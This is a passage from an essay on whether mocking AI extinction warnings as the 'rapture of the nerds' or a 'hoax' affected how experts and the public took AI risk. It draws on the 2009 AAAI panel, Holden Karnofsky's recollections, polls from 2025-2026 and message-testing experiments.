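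The closest available figures are for online searches. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after leading AI scientists and executives signed a public statement about the risk in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots. These figures measure interest in the subject, not in the joke. But if few people were curious about AI and extinction, probably few had heard anyone mock the idea.

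The phrase stuck among people who already cared about the singularity. The SF Encyclopedia uses it to explain the concept. In April 2023 a blogger complained in *We need a new word for the historical singularity* that "technological singularity" had been an important and useful term with a clear meaning until it became the "Rapture of the Nerds". This is the most direct complaint on record that the joke did damage, though it comes from one person and concerns the term rather than public views of AI risk.

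"Doomer" now seems a more natural insult than "Rapture of the Nerds" for people who expect a catastrophe. It is short and, unlike "Rapture", fits people who think everyone will die. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), an Axios story from September, has "AI doomers" in its headline.

### Did ridicule cost AI risk a hearing among experts?

In one case, talk of a singularity helped prompt a scientific society to examine AI risk. Eric Horvitz's remark that technologists' ideas resembled the Rapture comes from The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was explaining why it had asked a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. He had felt that the association would have to make a statement sooner or later, "given the rising voice of the technorati"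 and of people worried about intelligent machines.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control. They put Kurzweil's utopia at one end of a spectrum of radical views and stories about runaway robots at the other. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely both were. Some members still wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion properly, and the panel generally supported work on checking how complex systems behave.

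The religious comparison probably didn't cause this verdict. Horvitz made his remark to the press about five months after the panel met, and he and Selman recorded a simpler reason for doubt, which was that AI scientists openly described progress in their field as somewhat disappointing. Researchers who had watched machines improve slowly for decades would have doubted an intelligence explosion no matter what people called it.

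The best testimony about the harm of ridicule comes from Holden Karnofsky, a funder who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later helped to run Open Philanthropy, which makes large grants. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he wrote that when he first heard about Yudkowsky's institute in 2007, he thought its subject deserved more serious attention than it was getting. But a wide variety of people found the institute's views "wacky" and "silly", and hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them. He assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them.

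He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on AI. They seemed uninterested in the subject, or reluctant to discuss it for fear of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it. If he was right, the ridicule was self-reinforcing, because researchers kept quiet to protect their reputations and outsiders like Karnofsky took their silence for an informed opinion.

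Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014. He found its message clearer and more careful than the institute's but very similar, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or attack it. Instead the book received a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Since the basic argument had hardly changed, its presentation and the author's standing probably mattered a lot. Bostrom had also avoided the word "singularity", partly because of its millenarian associations.

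But Karnofsky also had other reasons for his early doubts. The institute's staff seemed to overestimate their abilities and thought they might build artificial general intelligence themselves, well ahead of anyone else. He had also expected future AI to be a tool that people consult rather than an agent that acts for itself. Progress in machine learning made him less confident of this at about the time the book appeared. His account is good evidence that embarrassment helped to keep people from giving AI risk proper consideration before about 2014. But the insults he remembered were "wacky" and "silly", and people could easily have used those words even if nobody had ever compared the idea to the Rapture.

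Some eminent researchers held out much longer. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told TIME in 2023 that he used to raise the subject with job applicants to see their reactions, because many people found it "completely bonkers". Since the early 2000s, after reading a book by Kurzweil, he had put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50 percent. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought he was "pretty crazy". Both changed their minds in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The joke was still in circulation then, so the more likely reason is that AI systems had become much better.

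Experts who still disagree with the warnings can have technical reasons too. One respondent to a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), thought the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all!" Another considered unethical corporations a more pressing danger than an evil AI.

*Big bang, low bar* describes two dismissive articles from 2023. Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. A week later, The Washington Post quoted critics who said that claims about existential risk sounded "closer to a religion than research". The religious comparison didn't keep the subject out of politics. By then officials were discussing existential risk in the White House and 10 Downing Street, and that November the British government held an international summit on AI safety.

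### What do the polls show?

In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64 percent of adults thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

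Earlier polls had similar results, including Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and one in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*:

| Poll | Who answered | What they rated | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | The development of AI technology in the US | 64% | 27% | 8% |
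| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | The advance of AI | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Fox News, early 2026 | US registered voters | The use of AI in the US | About 60% | About 30% | 6% |

The first two results differ more than they appear to, because another 16 percent of Pew's respondents were not sure. Excluding them, 75 percent chose "too quickly", compared with 65 percent in the AP-NORC poll. A difference of a few points between pollsters may therefore not indicate whether opinion has changed.

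These questions are also about speed, and people can think AI is moving too fast without worrying about extinction. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Seven in ten respondents to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that more adults expected AI to harm society than to help it.

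Trippenbach and colleagues describe polls that bear more directly on AI risk. In several of them, about 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI, and this share was holding steady in 2025. Yet most people thought a catastrophe was unlikely. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

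The joke didn't leave the public relaxed about AI, but it could have made people somewhat less worried. Nobody knows how worried they would be if they had never heard AI risk compared to religion, and no known poll has measured whether they have heard the comparison.

### What happens when people read the warnings?

A fairly inexpensive experiment could answer the question. Researchers could give everyone the same warning about AI, then show some of them a critic who calls it "the rapture of the nerds" and others a critic who raises a technical objection, and compare how worried the two groups are afterwards. No known experiment has tested this or any other religious label, but several have tested the warnings themselves.

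The largest study is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

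People who read about threats to humanity rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. It did not appear in the third experiment, which was the largest.

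These results count against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the warnings might still affect funding, expertise or regulators' attention, which a survey of the public can't detect. Likewise, the joke could have mattered without affecting public opinion if it embarrassed a few dozen researchers and funders.

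In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording matters when the content stays the same. Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans read neutral articles about AI. Some versions described the systems in human terms, such as "how they think", and others in mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, which lowered their opinion of AI's effect on society and their confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether these readers became more afraid of losing control of AI.

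An experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests that readers respond more to a text's substance than to its style, which is some reason to doubt that a nickname alone would change many minds. But "rapture of the nerds" also makes people who warn about AI look foolish, and nothing in the experiment did that.

A long argument can persuade people who are willing to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. The audience had chosen to come and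 was already unusually worried, so the figures are weak evidence about the general public.

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. The researchers, who want to mobilise the public, suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect an AI takeover with anything in their own lives. They also blame Hollywood for making the danger seem to belong with "superhero villains". Hollywood is a more plausible cause than MacLeod, since far more people have seen *The Terminator* than have read *The Cassini Division*.

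### "I am the Hoax Buster"

Politicians can dismiss AI risk without comparing it to religion. On 14 September 2026 President Trump wrote on his social network, "I am the Hoax Buster", and said he was now breaking the hoax that AI would take over and destroy the world. According to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he compared the idea to warnings about climate change, which he has also dismissed. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. In October Ortutay and Sanders wrote that he had also resisted calls to slow AI development, because of concerns that China would gain an advantage.

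"Hoax" is a harsher accusation than "Rapture" because it implies that the people giving the warning are trying to fool others rather than fooling themselves. Other critics treat the danger as fiction. Emma Hoes used the phrase "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results of her own experiments, and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls this "beyond obnoxious".

In the AP-NORC poll, which began ten days after Trump's post, 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, the figures were 66 and 71 percent. The gap between the parties therefore grew from 5 points to 22 by September, as you might expect if Trump had persuaded some of his supporters. But different organisations ran the polls, and much else happened that summer, so his post may have had little to do with the change.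 More than half of Republicans still thought AI was developing too quickly after Trump had called the danger a hoax.
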